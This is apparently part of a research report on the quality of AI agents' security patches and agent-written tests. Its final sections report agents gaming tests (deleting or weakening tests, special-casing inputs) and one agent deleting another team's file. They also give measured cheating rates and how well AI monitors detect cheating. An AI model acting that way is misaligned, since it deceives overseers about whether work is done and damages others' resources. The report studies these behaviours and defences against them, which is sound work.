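A vulnerability can have more than one sound fix. If the maintainers' test requires the exact wording of their own patch's error message, an equally secure patch with a different message will fail. Le and colleagues acknowledge that some developers' tests may be too narrow, and they treat the pass rate as a lower bound on the quality of patches. They don't report how many of the 33 rejected Opus patches were sound alternatives, so the model's real success rate was probably between 61% and 90%.

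Correct patches can also fail because of the test setup. In one case, an agent fixed a flaw in the Fiber web framework and improved an existing test. The maintainers had changed the same test, so the evaluation software couldn't add their version and recorded a failure. Le and colleagues now restore any test files the agent has changed before they add the maintainers' version.

Evidence from ordinary coding tasks supports the objection. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which people examined 77 patches that behaved differently from the official fix. They judged 22 wrong and 4 right, and could not decide on the other 51. A difference from the official fix is therefore a good reason to examine a patch more closely, but it doesn't prove the patch wrong.

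The objection is weaker against comparisons of a program's output on valid inputs. Shen and colleagues reviewed all 18 Codex patches that had failed only this comparison and found that none had properly fixed the flaw. In Meta's sample, the comparison rejected none of the five patches that experts considered sound. Both samples are small, but the results suggest that overly strict checks explain little of the gap in those two studies.

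Another approach is to rewrite the tests. *PatchEval-Verified*, a set of 230 vulnerabilities in Go, JavaScript and Python projects, has tests that aim to accept any valid repair, even if it differs from the official patch. An agent using the model Qwen 3.7 Plus repaired 144 of the vulnerabilities, or 63%. This figure isn't directly comparable with those in the Northwestern study because the tasks and model differ, but it shows that some patches still fail under less restrictive tests.

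In the PHP example, the defensive patch rightly fails the developer's test because it rejects a call that PHP's rules allow. When any patch fails a developer's test, a team should ask whether the test requires something that users rely on or only a detail of how the maintainers wrote their fix.

### Checking a flaw that nobody has fixed before

When a company finds a new flaw in its own software, the two most informative checks are unavailable, because there is no official patch to compare with and no developer's test to run. The agent also has no earlier fix to copy.

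The company can still run variant attacks, and it can compare the patched program with the flawed one on harmless inputs. Shen and colleagues suggest this comparison but call it weaker, because a correct patch sometimes has to change the old behaviour. In mruby, for example, the old program could give wrong answers without crashing, and a correct patch would have to change those answers.

An engineer can also write the missing test before the agent starts. For PHP's range(), the engineer would list a few unusual calls that should work and a few that should give an error. Writing this test takes some knowledge of the program, but much less effort than reading every patch.

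According to *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026), expert review is usually reliable but takes too much work for today's backlogs of vulnerabilities. A reviewer with little time can start by looking at where the agent changed the code. If the patch only adds a check where the program crashed, the reviewer should ask where the bad value came from and whether any other part of the program uses it.

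## What happens when agents' security patches reach real projects?

People who maintain software now receive vulnerability reports faster than they can deal with them. CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws, gained 88,601 entries between January and 29 October 2026, more than twice as many as in the same months of 2025, according to Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA*. Many of the flaws are in open-source projects, where mostly unpaid volunteers read the reports, write the fixes and release the new versions. Evans (2026) writes in *Private vulnerability reporting is reshaping open source security on GitHub* that researchers are also using GitHub's private reporting channel "at record scale".

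An agent could work through the backlog for a few dollars a patch, but an experiment by the company 1Password suggests that most agent-written patches for complicated flaws are faulty. Other researchers dispute the experiment's methods. Two programmes that sent reports and patches to open-source projects had more encouraging results, though security specialists checked the agents' work before the maintainers saw it.

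### Six difficult flaws and 6,480 patches

In 2026, the password manager company 1Password set up a security research team called Off-by-1 Labs. In the team's first study, *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had two models try to repair six serious flaws in open-source software, including the Linux kernel, Google Chrome and the mail server Exim. They chose flaws whose official fixes changed several files, functions or paths through the code. All six had become public between 26 March and 12 May 2026, so the models were unlikely to have seen the fixes in training.

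OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 each made 540 attempts to patch each flaw. In each attempt, the agent wrote a patch in one go, revised its patch with the help of a test for the flaw, or explored freely. The researchers wrote nine sets of instructions for each flaw, some of which gave the wrong cause or fix. They excluded 400 attempts in which a model seemed to have looked up the official patch.

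1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), which the company revised in October, gives the results for the other 6,080:

| Result | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw without unwanted changes | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw open, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

Some patches in the middle row rejected valid inputs along with malicious ones, much like the defensive patch for PHP's range() function.

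The share of clean fixes rose to 31% when the instructions contained only correct information, and fell to 15% when they were wrong about the cause or the fix. A mistaken diagnosis in a bug report could therefore roughly halve an agent's chance of producing a clean fix.

Some of the successful patches were also fragile. Spring AI, a toolkit for adding AI to Java programs, passed users' text to a component that could run it as code. A robust fix would replace that component with a restricted one. Both models often kept the component and made certain characters in the text harmless, which stopped the known attack but could still let a differently worded attack through. More than a third of the patches that counted as fixing their flaw had a weakness of this kind.

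An attempt cost $2.11 on average with ChatGPT and $2.81 with Opus, including automated validation. At a success rate of 26%, a clean patch costs roughly $8 to $11 to produce. That price doesn't include the work of telling each clean patch apart from the nearly three unclean ones produced along with it.

### Models graded the patches

Models also did most of the grading. The model that wrote a patch graded it in a fresh session, the other model graded it separately, and the researchers averaged the two scores. They reviewed some patches by hand, particularly where the models disagreed.

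In flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile critique, the security blogger Davi Ottenheimer points out that the August paper's automated grades matched the researchers' own only 65.9% of the time. The study had five categories, so some disagreements may have been minor, such as whether a working fix had changed other behaviour. Even so, the 26.0% figure is much less precise than its decimal place implies.

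The graders also used the official fixes as an answer key, but the fix for "Copy Fail" contained an off-by-one error. Copy Fail is a flaw that lets an ordinary user take full control of a Linux computer. The maintainers corrected the error in their next change, but the answer key didn't include that correction. Of 783 patches for Copy Fail, 248 repeated the error, and the graders noticed it in only 24.

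For the Chrome flaw, about 40% of the patches that took the right approach just moved the problem to another part of the code. The graders marked many of these as clean.

Ottenheimer uses these mistakes to argue that the published figures are false. The mistakes are good reasons to doubt the exact numbers, but both made the patches look better than they were. 1Password reported that 4.5% of patches introduced a new vulnerability. Counting the 224 unnoticed errors in the Copy Fail patches would raise the share to about 8%. The graders may have been too harsh on the other four flaws, but these mistakes don't suggest that the models did better than 1Password reported.

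The effect of correct guidance is also uncertain. flyingpenguin, quoting the August paper, gives a fix rate of 65.0% with correct guidance, while 1Password's revised account gives 31%. The two figures may cover different sets of instructions. Both accounts put the rate with wrong guidance at about 15%, a large drop from either figure.

### The dispute over the study

In September, the security company Trail of Bits published a review, "1Password's AI patching benchmark is misleading". Wheeler summarises its objections in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF): some instructions required agents to apply the wrong fix, some prohibited testing, and the models ran at their default reasoning settings instead of the highest available.

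The wrong instructions explain only part of the poor result, since the success rate was still 31% without them. The ban on testing seems a stronger objection, because a company would normally let an agent run the program. The effect of the default settings is harder to judge. Codex gained little from a higher spending limit in Shen and colleagues' benchmark, but raising the spending limit isn't the same as raising the reasoning setting.

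Trail of Bits also counted how many patches blocked the exploit that came with the flaw. Excluding those that seemed to use the official fix, 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) blocked it. Trail of Bits acknowledges that this is far too generous as a success rate. Blocking one exploit is not a full repair, so the 86% is compatible with the 26%. Shen and colleagues' benchmark showed the same kind of gap.

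Another objection is that the study didn't ask programmers to fix the same six flaws under the same conditions, so it is hard to say how bad 26% is. Ottenheimer notes that the paper examines the quality of human fixes in only two projects, and both fixes were faulty. One was the first Copy Fail fix. The other came from the maintainers of the web server freenginx, who replaced a Trail of Bits patch with their own and introduced a way for visitors to crash the server. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, especially as the paper may have discussed them because they went wrong.

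In *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, Hussain (2026) criticises the paper's scholarship. The paper claims there was "very little prior work" and cites 19 sources, mostly company blog posts, but not Meta's patching benchmark. It also calls comments from three people in the industry "peer review". These are real faults in a paper presented as research, but they don't show whether the 26% figure is too high or too low.

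Several parties to the dispute have a stake in it. Trail of Bits works with OpenAI on a patching programme that the 1Password paper criticises, and OpenAI makes one of the two models in the study. 1Password was using the paper to launch its research team. According to Hussain, who also used to work at Trail of Bits, that company was the most recent former employer of everyone who wrote the paper.

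In its October revision, 1Password replied that it had modelled constraints that developers might plausibly face, including default settings, cost limits and wrong information. It acknowledged feedback that these constraints may have held the agents back, and said a useful next question was whether stronger checking would change the results. It also released all 6,480 patches and its software, so critics can grade the patches themselves.

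The paper's title has also changed. It originally referred to "Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches", but 山下 (2026), in *AI生成の“修正パッチ”、4回に3回は「欠陥あり」 1PasswordがChatGPT＆Claudeで6080件検証*, gives a later version that refers to "Complex, Novel Vulnerabilities". The August text had stated this limit clearly, but Wheeler says news summaries often left it out. Even the podcast *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026), which praises the study's scientific approach, has a title that could apply to any AI patch.

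Wheeler presents both the study and the objections, and advises developers not to assume that AI can correctly fix every vulnerability. He adds that AI can be especially good at fixes of one line or a few neighbouring lines, once the problem has been identified, and that the evidence applies only to the models of 2026. His reading seems fair. The study's size can also make its results look more certain than they are. It tested more than 1,000 patches per flaw, which is enough to measure success on those six flaws well, but success rates varied widely between them, so a different six could easily have produced a different average.

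### What maintainers accepted

Patch the Planet, a programme run by Trail of Bits and OpenAI, helps open-source projects find and fix security flaws. In its first week, dozens of engineers used models such as GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI's model for security work, to look for flaws in 19 projects, including Python, the Go language and the download tool cURL. The engineers decided which findings were real and worked on the fixes with the maintainers.

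Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports 64 pull requests from that week, of which maintainers had already merged 37. The engineers also filed 51 public issues, 19 of which were closed with a fix. Some of the pull requests added tests, scanning tools or features that maintainers had been meaning to write, so the 58% merge rate doesn't measure how often AI security patches succeed.

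Good reports can help even when the maintainers write the patches themselves. The engineers privately reported several flaws in aiohttp, a Python library for web programs. One flaw could give a cookie too wide a reach after it was saved and reloaded. The maintainers wrote and merged all eight fixes within hours.

By late August, Trail of Bits had listed 2,036 potential bugs in 70 codebases. Maintainers had merged fixes for 466, and fixes for another 213 were awaiting a decision. The other 1,357 can't all be counted as genuine flaws without a fix, because the total includes reports that people closed during triage, when they sort real and urgent reports from the rest.

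GitHub and its parent company Microsoft ran a smaller trial called the Codename MDASH pilot. MDASH is Microsoft's system for finding vulnerabilities, in which different agents scan the code, debate the findings, remove duplicates and try to exploit the flaws. InfoQ (2026) reports Microsoft's claim that MDASH found 96% of the known past flaws in one Windows component and all of those in another. Those figures don't measure how many false alarms it raises.

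In the pilot, GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects (Wolf and Cochran, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, 2026). GitHub's security team removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed each remaining problem by hand and proposed a fix before anyone contacted the maintainers, according to 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026).

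By 15 November, the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, but only 14 of the fixes had reached an official release, so most users were still running the flawed code.

| Programme and date | Work submitted | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Patch the Planet, first week | 64 pull requests | 37 merged (58%) |
| Patch the Planet, first week | 51 public issues | 19 closed with a fix (37%) |
| Patch the Planet, late August | 2,036 potential bugs | 466 fixes merged (23%), 213 fixes open |
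| MDASH pilot, mid-November | 99 private reports | 55 fixed (56%), 14 of them released |

These percentages show that maintainers will accept a lot of AI-assisted security work when experts check it first. They aren't directly comparable with each other, because a pull request already contains a fix, whereas a report may still need one. They also can't be compared with 1Password's 26%, because specialists had removed much of the bad work before the maintainers saw it.

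Neither programme's published figures show how many patches maintainers rewrote before merging or reverted afterwards. Maintainers sometimes accept a report but not the patch that comes with it, as freenginx did. Faults in a merged patch can also emerge much later. The Bun team was still finding regressions weeks after merging the Rust port, and a gap in a security patch may stay hidden until somebody exploits it.

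### Scanner backlogs inside companies

Companies that use agents to clear scanner findings publish even less about the results. Cognition's figure of 1.5 minutes per vulnerability, for instance, measures only speed.

The time an agent takes per fix can be misleading because it leaves out the time an engineer spends reading the fix. Suppose a bank has 10,000 scanner findings. At 1.5 minutes each, an agent would need 250 hours to write all the fixes, and several agents working at once could finish in a day or two. If an engineer then spent 15 minutes reading each fix, that would take 2,500 hours, well over a year of full-time work.

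The bank saves most of that time only if some fixes don't need reading. The best candidates are fixes for routine findings, such as an unsafe parser with a standard replacement, because automated checks can catch most mistakes in these fixes. If 80% of the findings are routine, the bank has 2,000 fixes left to read, which takes 500 hours. It would still be sensible to read a random sample of the routine fixes to find out how many mistakes the checks miss.

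Sorting the backlog is therefore an important part of the work. A finding may look routine because the scanner points to a single line, even though the cause is elsewhere.

### Why checking has become the bottleneck

A maintainer of Netty, a networking library that took part in the MDASH pilot, told GitHub and Microsoft that the bottleneck was now fixing vulnerabilities, which depended on the maintainers' limited time, rather than finding them. An ImageMagick maintainer said it took 30 minutes to an hour just to read and understand a typical security report, 商傳媒 reports.

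At that rate, even 2,000 raw findings would have taken 1,000 to 2,000 hours to read, while the 99 checked reports would take between 50 and 99 hours across six projects. The seven researchers did part of the work instead, spending about two days per project on manual checks. That comes to about one hour per report if one person worked those two days, or nearly seven if all seven researchers did.

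Trail of Bits divides sorting reports into three jobs. Removing duplicates is the easiest, because even a simple AI tool can check whether a new report concerns the same lines of code as an open one. It is harder to filter out false positives and to judge how serious a flaw is. Without guidance, models tend to rate everything as critical.

Both jobs depend on knowing what a project promises its users. A report that a program "executes arbitrary code" may describe normal behaviour if the program is supposed to run any script its owner gives it, but the same behaviour would be an emergency in a program that opens email attachments. Trail of Bits found that the security documentation of PyCA, a group of Python encryption libraries, greatly reduced false positives because it gave the models this information. Writing down a project's security rules once takes much less work than explaining them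 in reply to every report.

Checking a patch for a complex flaw can take even longer than checking a report. Mierczuk and colleagues argue that judging such a patch often takes at least as much understanding as writing a good one. If so, the patch isn't really verifiable.

Wrong patches add to reviewers' work. If 26% of patches are clean, a reviewer reading them one at a time needs nearly four reviews on average to find a clean one. At 59%, the success rate of the best agent in Shen and colleagues' benchmark, it takes about 1.7. The second review of the same flaw should be quicker, since the reviewer already understands the code. But at 26%, an expert might well finish sooner by writing the patch themselves.

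Better automated checks can reduce the number of bad patches that reach a reviewer. In its comments on the 1Password study, Anthropic recommended that teams check patches mainly by running them rather than reading them, and that experts in the software still do the final review while models are at their current level. An agent can help by submitting a working attack, a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new, and a short explanation of the cause. The reviewer can then test this explanation first, which takes less effort than working out the cause alone.

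GitHub has tried to make reviewing less of a burden. Its *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* describes faster pages for large pull requests and a setting that temporarily limits what certain users can do in a project. These changes save maintainers some time but don't help them decide whether a patch is correct.

### A bad patch or a late one?

Careful review also delays the fix, and the software stays vulnerable until users receive it. Open-source projects often keep a flaw secret under an embargo while they prepare a patch. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) describes Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that embargoes now give less protection, because AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit. A small, unexplained change to the code that checks passwords might be enough. He concludes that projects need to patch and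 release software faster.

Whether a company should install an unreviewed patch depends on how likely an attack is and what a bad patch might do. Suppose a successful attack would cost the company £1 million, there is a 1% chance of one each day until the flaw is patched, and a proper review takes ten days. The expected cost of waiting for the review is then about £100,000.

In 1Password's results, 46% of patches closed the flaw, so installing an unreviewed patch straight away would avoid about £46,000 of that cost on average. But 20% of patches closed the flaw but also changed other behaviour. If that were the only possible harm, installing the patch would still be worthwhile on average as long as the change cost the company less than about £230,000. If the chance of an attack were only 0.1% a day, that limit would fall to £23,000.

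The real limits are lower, because some patches introduce new vulnerabilities and some that fail to close the flaw also break other things. The figures also come from complicated flaws. A patch for a routine flaw is more likely to work and should take less time to review, so skipping the review would save the company less time and carry less risk.

A patch that doesn't work does harm mainly when someone marks the flaw as fixed and everyone stops looking at it. A company that installs an emergency patch should therefore keep the flaw on its list of open flaws until a reviewer has confirmed the fix, and make sure it can quickly restore the old version if the patch breaks something. If attackers are already using the flaw, the company may also be able to switch off the affected feature, so that the software isn't open to attack while reviewers check the patch.

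## Can agents be trusted to write the tests, and to leave them alone?

Much of the evidence so far depends on tests that people wrote, such as Bun's test suite and the maintainers' tests for security patches. Agents now write many tests themselves. Writing tests differs from the other three kinds of task because a pass shows only that the code is consistent with the new test, and both could be wrong.

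### What the code does and what it should do

Suppose a cinema gives a discount to customers aged 65 and over, but a programmer mistakenly limits it to those aged 66 and over. An agent asked to write tests will probably start by reading the code, which is often its only description of the program. It may then write a test that expects a 65-year-old to pay full price, and that test will pass despite the mistake.

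This test records what the code does now. A test based on the cinema's price list would check whether the code does what it should, and would fail. When the code is right, both kinds of test check for the same result.

Tests that record what the code currently does suit a migration, but if the code is faulty, the expected results will be wrong too. When somebody later fixes a miscalculated discount, for example, the recorded test fails and makes the fix look like a regression. A developer then has to work out whether the code or the test is wrong. An agent told to make every test pass might put the fault back.

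Models had this tendency before agents became common. In *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024), a model was worse at recognising correct expected values when it saw them alongside faulty code. In one case it rejected an expected value because the code returned −2 instead.

### Why full coverage can miss a fault

Coverage, the share of a program's code that its tests run, is the most common measure of a test suite. The cinema's correct program has one line that applies the discount and another that charges full price. Tests at ages 30 and 70 run both lines, so coverage is 100%. Now suppose that somebody changes "65 and over" to "over 65" by mistake:

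| Customer's age | Correct program | Faulty program | Does a test at this age catch the fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Full price | Full price | No |
| 65 | Discount | Full price | Yes |
| 70 | Discount | Discount | No |

The tests at 30 and 70 still pass, and coverage stays at 100%. Only a test at 65 catches the fault, and it adds no coverage.

Mutation testing measures more directly how well tests catch faults. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small fault, such as a plus sign changed to a minus or "65 and over" changed to "over 65". It then runs the tests on every copy. The mutation score is the share of copies that fail at least one test.

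Some changes make no difference to what a program does. If the cinema records ages in whole years, "over 64" means the same as "65 and over", so every test gives the same result on both versions. No method can identify all such changes, so a perfect mutation score may be impossible, and an engineer can waste time trying to reach one.

Mutation testing also treats the current code as correct. If the cinema's code wrongly says "over 65" and a test expects full price at 65, the tool may plant a "fault" that is actually the correct rule, "65 or over". The test will fail on that copy, and the tool will count this as a success. A high mutation score shows that the tests are sensitive to changes in the code, but a suite full of locked-in faults could still score well.

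### How often do generated tests lock faults in?

For *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026), Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis planted faults in 145 past pull requests to the open-source Python projects SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. They kept only faults that the project's own tests missed but that a model could write a test to catch when it saw the correct and faulty versions together.

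Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then acted as a developer's assistant. It received the code from before the pull request and the faulty code from after it, but not the correct version. It had to write a test that ran the changed lines and could revise it for up to six rounds until it passed. The researchers ran each of the 16,416 resulting tests on both the faulty and the correct code.

| Result of the test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
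|---|---|---|---|
| Passes only on the faulty code, so it locks the fault in | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Passes only on the correct code, so it reveals the fault | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Passes on both | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Fails on both | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

Most test-writing tools would have discarded even the few tests that revealed a fault, because they keep a test only if it passes on the current code. Of the tests that such a tool would keep, between 11% and 29%, depending on the project, treated the faulty behaviour as correct.

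One planted fault in SciPy reversed a check for a missing setting. The function then raised an error during normal use, and the model wrote a test that required the error. Between 37% and 57% of the tests that required faulty behavior expected an error. A reviewer with little time could therefore start with tests that expect normal use to fail.

The researchers also followed the harmful tests through each project's later pull requests. By the end, 83% to 91% still locked in their fault, and nearly all the others dropped out because somebody had rewritten the faulty code. The high share isn't very surprising, since the researchers put the same fault back after every change. More worryingly, tests that the projects' developers wrote later caught only 6% of these faults in Qiskit and 8% in pandas, although they caught 36% in SciPy.

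Every test in the experiment was for code with a fault that the existing tests had missed. A test can't lock in a fault that isn't there, so these percentages don't mean that one agent-written test in six is harmful in general. Haiku 4.5 is also a small model from 2025, and a stronger one might detect more of the faults. But even a stronger model can't determine from the code alone that the number on the cinema's price list is 65.

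### Aiming tests at particular faults

Meta has used mutation testing to choose which tests a model should write. The system in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) starts with a description of a past privacy bug. A model adds a similar bug to another part of the code. If the existing tests still pass, the model writes a test that passes on the original code and fails on the faulty version. Every test that reaches an engineer has therefore caught at least one fault that the existing tests missed.

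The system examined 10,795 classes (units of code) from products such as WhatsApp and Instagram, and produced 571 tests. Almost half, 277, added no line coverage, so a team that judged tests by coverage would have discarded them. An older Meta tool, designed only to increase coverage, produced tests for six times as many classes, but its tests caught only 2.4% of the planted faults, while the new system's caught 15%.

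Even 15% leaves most of the planted faults uncaught, though Meta used Llama 3.1, a model from 2024. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025) reports mutation scores of about 89% from a system that tells a model which planted faults its tests missed and lets it try again. That system was evaluated on short programming exercises, which are much easier to test than a messaging app.

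Meta's engineers reviewed 191 of the new system's tests in December 2024 and accepted 73%. Messenger engineers accepted 90% and WhatsApp engineers 56%, although the WhatsApp group rated its tests at least as relevant to privacy. Foster and colleagues suggest that the teams had different standards. If so, the acceptance rate depends nearly as much on the reviewers as on the tests. Engineers considered only 36% of the tests relevant to privacy, and accepted many others because they covered an awkward case or untested code.

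All these tests pass when the model writes them, so they can't reveal a bug already in the code. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* calls this limitation the "Regression Only Trap". The alternative is a test meant to fail on a proposed change, before anyone merges it.

*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company produces such tests. A model infers the purpose of a proposed change from its code, title and summary. It then lists ways the change could go wrong and plants each fault in the old code. It writes tests that pass on the old code but fail on the versions with planted faults, and the system runs these tests on the engineer's actual change.

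A failure shows that the change altered the program's behaviour, but the engineer may have wanted that. If the cinema deliberately raises the discount age to 67, a test at 65 should fail. Meta uses fixed rules and AI judges to remove likely false alarms, which cuts human review by about 70%. It then asks the engineer in a short message whether the new behaviour is intended.

In about six weeks, Meta sent 41 of these messages. Eight led to confirmed bugs, four of which would have caused serious failures. The other 33 interrupted somebody for no clear benefit, but engineers said dismissing one took only a few minutes. For Meta, where a serious failure can affect billions of people, catching those bugs is well worth the interruptions. A small company with less to lose might be more annoyed by four false alarms for every bug.

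Meta's method works because the model finds a specific difference in behaviour, and the engineer who made the change only has to judge whether that difference is right. However, the tests have to pass on the old code, so they can't check new features.

### The tests that agents add to real projects

Experiments with planted faults show which faults tests can catch. Studies of real projects mostly describe what the tests look like, because nobody has a full list of the faults in the code.

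*Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) compared 18,375 merged pull requests that involved agents with 95,759 that showed no sign of them, all from the same 391 Java projects. Of the pull requests that involved agents, 60.1% changed tests, compared with 59.4% of the others. But projects that use agents heavily may have different testing habits from those that don't. Among pull requests of similar size in the same project, the odds of a change to the tests were 1.65 times as high when an agent was involved.

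Agents mostly added tests. Pull requests involving agents were more likely to add tests than human pull requests of the same size, and less likely to modify or delete existing tests. Adding a test is fairly self-contained, whereas changing one requires understanding what it checks and why it should change. Milanese and colleagues cite a benchmark in which agents repaired failing tests but did worst on tests that still passed without checking the new behaviour. For example, if a cinema's discount rises from 10% to 15%, a test that only checks that the discounted price is below the full price will still pass, so no failure prompts the agent to update it.

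The tests that agents added were in most respects structured much like those in human pull requests, but they were more likely to check at least one result. In the 95 projects that the researchers could build, the two groups' tests covered new code about equally well. Some pull requests in the human group may have involved agents that left no trace, which would make the groups look more alike than they are.

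*Beyond Test Presence* (Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues, 2026) looked at assertions, the lines in a test that compare an actual result with an expected one. A strong assertion might require a ticket to cost exactly £9, while a weak one might require only that the ticket has a price. In the paper's sample of about 205,000 test files, 85.4% of agents' assertions were strong, compared with 88.1% of people's.

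The difference is probably smaller than it appears. The analysis software couldn't classify 11.6% of the agents' assertions, compared with 1.5% of the human ones. Apart from these, at most 3% of the agents' assertions and 10% of the human ones were weak. The software also judged assertions by their form, so it would count a test that requires an exact price as strong even if the price was wrong.

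Agents' tests tried nearly twice as many kinds of unusual input, such as zero, empty text and missing values. That is useful, but the list didn't include boundaries specific to a program, such as the cinema's age threshold of 65. Agents' tests also contained more features that can make a test pass on one run and fail on the next. For instance, a test that works out a customer's age from today's date may fail after the customer's next birthday.

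Agents may also rely too much on mocks, which are stand-ins for real components. A test of the cinema's booking page shouldn't charge a real card, so it might use a mock that always returns "payment accepted". But if the payment company changes the format it requires, customers' payments will fail while the test keeps passing. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) examined more than 1.2 million commits (saved changes to code) and found that agents were more likely than other authors to add mocks. It doesn't establish how many of those mocks were unnecessary.

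*Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found that agents' tests often miss error handling, the code that runs when something goes wrong. According to Milanese and colleagues' summary of that study, agents' tests increased coverage of newly added code in only 35.9% of the Java pull requests that changed both code and tests, and in 22.5% of the Python ones. Some of the tests that didn't increase coverage may still be valuable, as Meta's were, but coverage measurements can't identify them.

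A project also can't assume that a merged test is a good one. *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (2026) found that maintainers merged agents' pull requests at similar rates whether or not they included tests. This suggests that tests had little influence on the decision, so reviewers probably don't read them closely.

### Passing the test without doing the work

Test gaming means passing a check without doing the work it is meant to verify. An agent that can't fix a program might delete the failing test, or weaken it so that any price will pass. It might instead add a special case to the program so that the discount works only for the three ages in the tests. In each case every test passes, and the team may think the program works.

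Some edits to tests are legitimate. If the cinema raises the discount age to 67, somebody has to change the test for age 65. The same edit would be gaming if the agent made it to avoid fixing a bug in the discount, so an automatic rule can't always separate the two.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured gaming without having to judge each edit. They altered the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. If the instructions implied that the answer was 2, one test might require 3. The researchers told agents to follow the instructions, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong, so an agent could pass only by cheating.

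GPT-5, the strongest model tested, cheated on 76% of the tasks based on real software projects when one expected value in the tests was wrong. On short programming exercises with the same kind of error, it cheated on only 2.9%. Allowing repeated attempts raised the average cheating rate on one set of project tasks from 33% to 38%, so agents that keep failing may be more likely to cheat.

These models are now more than a year old. The rates also come from tasks that agents could not complete honestly, which are much less common in ordinary work. They are most relevant to a team that leaves an agent running until every test passes, because if one of those tests is wrong, the agent cannot pass them all honestly.

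The AI safety company Gray Swan published more recent figures in December 2026. For its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, it ran agents on 25 scenarios and counted how often they cheated. 东方财富网's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026) gives the results at both ends of the range:

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
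| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan's definition of cheating is wider than test gaming. It includes interfering with a scoring system, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one example, an agent told to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was using. So we can't tell from the table how often each model will tamper with a company's tests. But the models differ so much that the choice of model probably matters a lot, and the best results suggest that developers can train most of this behaviour out.

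It is hard to tell how often agents game tests in everyday use. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects public complaints about agents, and an AI classifier labelled 45 of 3,607 complaints as test tampering. Nobody has verified these complaints, and people can report only the tampering they notice.

### What the defences can and cannot stop

The simplest defence is to tell the agent not to cheat. On ImpossibleBench's short exercises, strict instructions reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% when the tests contradicted each other. On tasks from real projects, the rate fell only from 66% to 54%.

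*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested a similar approach with 22 models on cybersecurity exercises, where cheating usually meant looking up the answer. The strictest instructions reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% of attempts. However, four models cheated more after a warning, and some of the remaining cheating shifted from web searches to probing the test system. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview by MIRI, a research institute that studies AI risk, reports that agents sometimes ignore such instructions even when they mention them in their reasoning.

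Letting agents stop and ask for human help can also reduce cheating. When Zhong and colleagues gave agents this option, GPT-5's cheating rate on contradictory project tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and the rate for o3, an older OpenAI model, fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. The option is easy to offer, but it slightly reduced success on ordinary tasks.

A team can also stop the agent from editing the tests. This worked well for models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by changing tests, but it doesn't prevent an agent from adding special cases to the program. When the intended behaviour changes, a person also has to approve each edit to a test. That is still less work than reading the whole change, since edits to existing tests are usually a small part of it.

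Hidden tests are harder to game, because an agent can't write a special case for an input it has never seen. In Zhong and colleagues' experiment, hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero, but agents also solved fewer of the ordinary tasks. Bun's agents relied on seeing which tests failed. A sensible compromise is to give the agent one set of tests to work with and keep another for accepting the result. The second set becomes less useful each time the agent learns why it failed those tests, so a team that allows many retries should keep some of them back until the end.

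Another option is to have a second AI watch for cheating. The AI monitors that Zhong and colleagues tried caught 86% to 89% of cheating on short exercises, but only 42% to 65% on tasks from real projects, where a suspicious edit is harder to tell from a reasonable one. A team could also measure how often its own agent cheats by planting a shortcut in a few trial tasks and recording whether the agent takes it. Efroni (2026) uses this method in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* so that the count doesn't depend on anyone's judgement.

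### Separate authors and stronger tests

One agent can write the code while another writes the tests from the written requirement, without seeing the code. The second agent is then less likely to copy the first one's mistakes, but two agents built on the same model may still misread an unclear requirement in the same way.

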